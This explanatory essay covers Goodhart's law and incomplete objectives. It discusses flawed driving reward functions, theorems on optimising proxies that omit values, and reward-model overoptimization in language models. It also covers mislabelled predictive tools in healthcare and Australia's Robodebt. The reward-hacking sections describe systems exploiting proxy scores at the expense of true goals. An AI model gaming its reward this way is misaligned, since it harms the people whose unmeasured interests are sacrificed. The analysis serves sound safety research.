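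Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, since the option with the highest score is still the best one to pick. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because statistics provides a rule for discounting high scores. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that it may just be ordinary error and have little to do with Goodhart's point, which was about things going unexpectedly wrong.

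In the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the measure and the goal were correlated. For example, if a dosing program has data only on small doses of a drug, and larger doses worked better within that range, it might recommend a poisonous dose.

The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting answers by its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

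The *adversarial* form involves other people with their own aims, such as spammers who misspell the words a filter looks for. A reward can give people such aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered money for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. These forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, discounting a high score corrects for an applicant's luck but won't stop a spammer from finding another spelling.

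### What driving rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues looked for such flaws in reward functions that experts had published. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten closely, writing to their authors for missing details. Nine had enough information to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

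One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave one point for each metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracted only 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashed halfway would score about 500 points, while the parked car would score none.

For the two functions that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. One was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 point for getting across, took away 10 for a collision, and took away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. They estimated the total scores as follows:

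| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 0.8 |
| Stays parked for the full 20 seconds | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | −10.1 |

A successful crossing therefore scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, and a crash scores 9.1 points less, so about five successful crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every 0.11 kilometres would score about as well as a parked car. Under the other function, the break-even distance is 1.02 kilometres per crash.

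A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do, and its driving would still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine functions. Their estimate of the teenagers' crash rate is rough, because they multiplied the rate for the age group by 37, but a more precise one would hardly close so large a gap.

These results don't mean the programs drove like this. At least five of the nine functions came from work in the CARLA simulator, and another was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads. They also calculate that all nine functions score a completed trip above a crash, so a program that could drive perfectly would never score higher by crashing. The danger comes from a program that drives badly and should stay parked.

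Most of the value of a trip comes at its end, when the passenger arrives, so a program learning to drive gets little guidance before then. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called *reward shaping*. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

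Designers may also worry that a heavy penalty for collisions will produce a car that never moves. A program crashes often early in training, so under such a penalty it may correctly learn that, at its current skill, staying still scores better than driving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving gets better.

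Trial and error also played a part. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them until the program drove acceptably. This catches glaring faults, but it fits the reward to one program and one length of training, and nobody knows how the reward will work with others. The reward functions may have worked well enough for training, but they poorly described what people want from a car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that work on autonomous driving still put too little emphasis on reward design.

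### When an omission does no harm

Every objective leaves out nearly everything, but most omissions don't matter. The cleaning robot's reward doesn't cover the weather, which the robot can't change, or the pictures on the wall, which it has no reason to touch. An omission causes harm only if the system affects the missing thing while pursuing its score and this leaves somebody worse off. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising changes to the environment in general, but note that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

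Side effects that people dislike also vary in importance, from mild ones that people can largely ignore to failures that threaten safety (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, 2020). Some are unavoidable, as when a robot can't push a box to its destination without dirtying a rug. The owner may well accept a dirty rug to get the box moved.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among those scores, higher ones tend to go with worse results.

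How much an omission matters also depends on what the system gains by exploiting it. A self-driving car's reward can safely leave out the colour of the seats, but if it leaves out the passengers' comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake hard because that gets it to the destination sooner. Under certain assumptions, one can prove that optimising an incomplete objective will eventually do damage.

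## When does pursuing an incomplete objective make things worse?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives one such proof. In its model, a person can change the world only through a robot, and she can tell it about only some of the things she values.

### The model and its two theorems

The person values L things, called *attributes*. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. Her true utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The robot's proxy covers only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and rises with each attribute it covers. Resources are scarce, so the robot can only reach states where a cost function C(s) is at most zero, and C rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The robot may take any path through the reachable states, as long as its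 proxy score eventually gets as high as it can.

The first theorem concerns the attributes that the proxy omits. If the robot's path settles at some state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

Every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise its score, so the robot could not yet have settled on a final state.

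This doesn't prove that anyone is worse off, because the best state for the person might happen to be one where the omitted attributes are at their minimum. The second theorem says when the harm has no limit. It states that the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is *compact* for every number u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that, if bₖ is below B, true utility eventually falls to u or lower. Compactness here means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. So if compactness holds, we can name any level of misery we like, and the robot will reach it provided that a single omitted attribute can fall far enough.

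The proof extends the argument from the first theorem. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by lowering attribute k a little further and using the freed resources to raise attributes the proxy measures. The resulting state scores higher than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u.

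### A feed with four values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to an imaginary social media feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and true utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer settles for A + B as the proxy.

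The feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it plenty of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting numbers, so suppose that it starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and that no value can fall below 0. The robot might then pass through these states:

| A, B, C, D | Sum of squares | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
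| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises at every step, while true utility climbs to its maximum of 20 and then falls below where it began. At first the robot has 20 units of unused budget, so it can raise A and B to about 3.74 each without lowering C or D. After that it has to trade C and D for A and B, and the early trades increase true utility. Lowering C from 6 to 5 frees 11 units, enough to raise A from 3.74 to 5, for a net gain of 0.26. But because the budget is based on squares, each further unit of A uses more of it. At (7, 7, 1, 1), lowering C from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which raises A by just 0.07. The robot still makes that trade because its score includes the gain in A but not the loss in C.

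Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four values they put in the proxy. But whether people end up worse off can depend on the starting state. If the feed begins at (1, 1, 5, 5), true utility starts at 12. The same robot with the same proxy ends in the same final state, worth 14.1, so people end up better off. A company that compared only the beginning and the end would conclude that its proxy worked, and would not learn that utility had reached 20 along the way.

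### How low can the neglected values fall?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. One is that the theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would do harm if some neglected value could fall low enough. In Neth's example, people care about two things, x and y, and true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither x nor y is below 0. The proxy is x alone. The compactness condition holds, but if the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, the robot ends at about (4.25, 0), which raises utility slightly.

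The floor under y keeps people from ending up worse off here. If y could fall to −1, the robot would end at about (4.29, −1), with a utility of 3.29, which is worse than the start. With a floor of −10, utility would end near −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the floor must be low enough, but whether it is depends on the system and can't be determined from the theorem. A feed's variety can fall only until every post is the same kind, whereas a community's well-being may have much further to fall.

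Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out reasonable utilities, including any utility with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose nothing can be worse than −100. Then the set of feasible states with a utility of at least −100 contains every feasible state. Lowering an attribute only reduces a state's cost, so attributes can fall without limit within this set, and the set is not compact. Neth also gives an example that replaces the utility x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the robot still pushes the world into the same corner, but compactness now fails. The condition therefore misses cases in which a proxy plainly does harm.

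One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the model, thought that the results relied heavily on the assumption that more of everything is always better, and that the theorems were fairly simple once put into plain prose. Another rejected the whole set-up because it seemed to assume an AI that could do anything, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. The feed shows that the mechanism doesn't need general abilities, since a ranking program only has to be able to trade one value for another. The point about testing is stronger, but testing works only if the engineers can see C and D falling, and they may have left those values out precisely because they could not measure them.

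### Two weaker conditions

Neth proposes replacing compactness with conditions that compare particular states. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in every reachable state that maximizes true utility. By the first theorem, the robot ends with every omitted attribute at its minimum, so under this condition it can't end in one of the best states. The feed satisfies the condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). However, the robot can miss the best state and still improve on its starting state, as the feed does when it starts at (1, 1, 5, 5).

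*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every reachable state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. If it holds, the robot will leave people worse off than it found them. Neth thinks the condition is often plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, an academic department trying to maximise its number of publications might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

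Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. When the feed starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), the proxy makes things worse, but Actual Balance fails because a state with D at 0 and the other three values at 5.77 has a utility of 17.3, higher than the starting 16. The same is true with C at 0. A looser version, which Neth uses in a footnote, requires only that states with *all* the omitted attributes at their minimum be worse than the present. The best such state for the feed has a utility of 14.1, so this version holds when the feed starts at 16 and fails when it starts at 12, correctly predicting in both cases whether the proxy makes things worse.

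Both of Neth's conditions still hold after the squeezing that broke compactness, because they depend only on how the states are ranked. Neth also measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best reachable state and the one where the robot ends, which for the feed is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. Measuring all four values would therefore be worthwhile if doing so lost the designer less than 5.9 in value. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the final one. It is 1.9 from the first starting point and −2.1, a gain, from the second.

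These results all describe where the robot ends up in the long run, not how soon it gets there. Neth concedes this, citing Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before a proxy fails. In a narrow system, the speed can determine whether the proxy does any harm. A company may replace its ranking program long before the program reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), in which case the proxy will only have helped.

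*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that even a proxy that includes every value can lead to very bad outcomes if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Suppose the feed's proxy were 10A + 10B + C + D. The robot would end near (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a true utility of about 15.5, still below the starting 16. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the true utility would rise to 17.9. How much the weights matter depends heavily on which states are reachable. A proxy that includes every value does at least guarantee that the robot will end in a state where no value can rise unless another falls.

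### Proxies that can never mislead

One might hope to find proxies that are safe however hard and however long a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define such a proxy precisely. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

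J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy leaves out a third of what she wants but is still unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a worse result for her. If she rewards it only for the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though she would prefer to have those two cleaned. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

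This tolerance disappears once the robot may act at random. The safe proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. A robot that has a 10% chance of cleaning the attic, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy score of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1. The proxy ranks the second robot higher even though its true value is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This still holds if the system is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the system chooses from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

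Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable because of policies that a system may never encounter, so a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking. They note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would not register that achievement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and would set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

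*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead examines when a proxy stops helping. It represents each policy as a point, based on how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The points fill a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem, and each reward has one direction in which it increases fastest. While a system is free to move in the proxy's direction, true reward also rises, provided that the two rewards' directions are less than a right angle apart. But when the system reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and its new direction may lower true reward. The feed makes a similar turn when it runs out of unused budget, but its boundary is curved, so the decline sets in gradually.

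### How much would a designer have to say?

If no simple proxy is safe forever, a designer could try to supply more information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a very capable agent would need. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and call a result catastrophic if it is much worse than what an agent that knew nothing would achieve. A robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but harmless, because a robot has to be good at something to do serious damage.

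Under their assumptions, a safe objective must carry at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose that the best outcomes score 1, that anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective would score 0.01 on average, with hardly any variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must carry at least about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs.

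So the result is alarming only if the real numbers are far worse than these, and Marklund and colleagues believe they are. They estimate that describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones proved impossible. The main theorem also assumes that the designer can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but leave other ways of generalising to future work. This is a serious gap, since the purpose of a reward model is to judge new cases from old ones.

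They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call "Goldilocks' law". Even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on doing nothing if the designer restrains the agent by the right amount.

### Measuring the turn in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied chatbots trained against a reward model. Measuring the true reward would have meant asking people to judge an enormous number of answers, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the *gold* reward. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They could then optimise a chatbot against a proxy and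 check the gold score at every stage.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the probabilities of its answers are the same as before and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand.

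In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the average gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it backfires later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point with best-of-n would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

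Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to a thousand answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to sixty thousand, which is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxy models had higher peaks and gentler declines. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Of the two sizes of chatbot they tested, the larger gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same distance and exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. In reinforcement learning, penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

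If the proxy score were the gold score plus random error following a bell curve, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would raise the gold score less than expected, as with the lucky job applicants, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

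One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Out of thirty thousand, its top answer was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Scores on individual questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and the gold model evidently judges riddles poorly. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from another model's judgments, but it can't measure how far those judgments are from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

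### What later experiments found

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without the reward model that Gao and colleagues studied, but the same problem occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes, and that it can appear before a model has finished its first pass through the training data.

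Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. The test of M's effect used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The advantage of √log M over log M was clear only with the larger proxies.

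Either way, adding data improves safety slowly. If the peak were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase K in line with log M. Increasing it more slowly gives up improvements that the data could support, while increasing it faster risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. The researchers have yet to test this rule with human judges or by training a chatbot, since their experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

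## How can a system that only makes predictions cause harm?

Many AI systems only produce a number, unlike robots that move boxes or programs that set prices. For example, a hospital's software may estimate how much care a patient will need next year, and staff then decide how to respond. If the number measures the wrong thing, staff who act on it can harm patients.

Developers train most predictive systems by supervised learning, so when they choose the *label*, the answer the system learns to predict, they are in effect choosing the objective.

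### A measure of need that predicted cost

American hospitals offer some patients with complex illnesses a care programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example. The Star Tribune identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro (*Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

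The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. Its inputs did not include race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45% for it.

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the software's inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely see, and to the patients' later medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

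Yet the software did its stated job well. A score R is *calibrated* across two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. When Y is cost, this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When Y is health, it was false.

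Both results can hold because hospitals spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of treatment for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four will both cost $6,000, so software that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, and distrust between patients and doctors.

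To see how much this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it describes an ideal, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software could have known in advance.

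A more practical test was to train new software on a different label. The researchers built three models from the same kind of data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
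| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models had similar accuracy by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. There was also some reason to choose cost, since hospitals ran the programme partly to save money.

Doctors made the final decision about most patients and had their records, so they could have corrected the scores, but the scores still largely determined who enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrollment rate for that band, would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

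### What happened afterwards

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a future version.

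In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the study had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

Later research has shown that improving a program's predictions of a proxy can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. Adding people's neighbourhoods to the program's inputs will help it predict arrests, but if the area itself has little effect on how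 people behave, the program will get worse at predicting crime. They prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it goes up with the proxy and down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

They tested the idea on an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, and another from 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. This approach is useful when a hospital can't get a better label, but somebody still has to understand how the proxy arises to know which inputs to drop.

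Spotting a bad label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients from the same data, half of them Black, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias.

American law has also changed, but it focuses on a tool's inputs. In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains a rule that bans health providers from discriminating through the tools they use to make decisions about care. Since May 2025, providers must also make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. The cost software used age and sex, so this duty would cover it. But if a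 developer removed those two inputs and kept cost as the label, providers would no longer have to check the product for discrimination, though the ban would still apply. A court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

### A shortcut in the X-rays

Predictions can also go wrong when the label is reasonable. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their data consisted of 158,323 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing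 scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new scans from those two places, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The score fell partly because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia scans from the two places, but only 20% of the others. A rule using only where each scan came from, which ranked every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan, scored 0.861.

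Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two places. Technicians put metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and the tokens looked different at different hospitals. But the network could identify scans without them, because most small regions of an NIH scan were enough to show its source.

This still doesn't prove that the pneumonia detectors used the shortcut, so Zech and colleagues varied how useful it was. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each place, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two. The results for three of the groups were:

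| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | Score on new scans from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the disease, the detectors did better on scans from familiar hospitals and worse on scans from an unfamiliar one. This is good evidence that the detectors relied on that clue. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the scans from there showed pneumonia. In the main experiments, performance fell significantly at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

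In the cost case, the software learned to predict its label well, but the label was wrong. More data of the same kind didn't help, as the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients showed. The pneumonia labels were roughly right, although Mount Sinai's counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used. The training data let the software predict these labels from either the lungs or the hospital, and nothing in the objective favoured the lungs. A stricter standard might have narrowed the gap between the hospitals, but the software could still have used any remaining difference as a shortcut.

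Nobody treated patients on the advice of these detectors. But a hospital might buy one because it scored 0.931, and then trust it when it clears patients who are ill. Testing at other hospitals would not catch every such fault. Zech and colleagues mention that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a program trained to find collapsed lungs may learn to look for the tube. It could then score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

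### Would a better objective have helped?

One question helps to separate these cases: would a better objective, with all else unchanged, have prevented the harm?

A better label would have fixed most of the problem with the cost software. The manufacturer came close to testing this when it changed the label, kept the rest of the system, and removed 84% of the bias. No label could have fixed Black patients' worse access to ordinary care. A better label would not have helped much with the pneumonia detectors, because even a perfect one would have left the shortcut in place. Balancing the data largely removed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

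The question is useful only if people could have stated and measured the better objective at the time. Otherwise the answer is always yes, because somebody can propose "avoid all harm" as the objective. Even when the answer is yes, the harm may have had other causes as well. For example, doctors could also have prevented much of the harm from the cost software by paying less attention to the scores.

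### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder case because it used no machine learning, only a rule that anyone could apply with a calculator. The government introduced it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed welfare overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. By the time it stopped in November 2019, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

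The scheme relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she studies, earns nothing and claims benefits. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If officials compare that average with her reports, they will conclude that she earned A$500 in each fortnight when she truthfully reported earning nothing, and will ask her to pay money back.

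Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits don't have them. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, said he warned about the practice in 2017 and thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". He adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

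The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

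A better rule would have prevented most of the false debts. If officials had compared people's reports with their actual earnings in each fortnight, the student would have owed nothing, even under the same ministers and managers. But collecting records of those earnings would have cost money, and the government wanted the scheme to improve its budget, so the bad proxy resulted partly from the government's own goal.

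The rule also doesn't explain why the scheme lasted so long. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it ran for almost three more years. In that time, tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission strongly criticised some of those bodies, including the Ombudsman's office. Its 57 recommendations included one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

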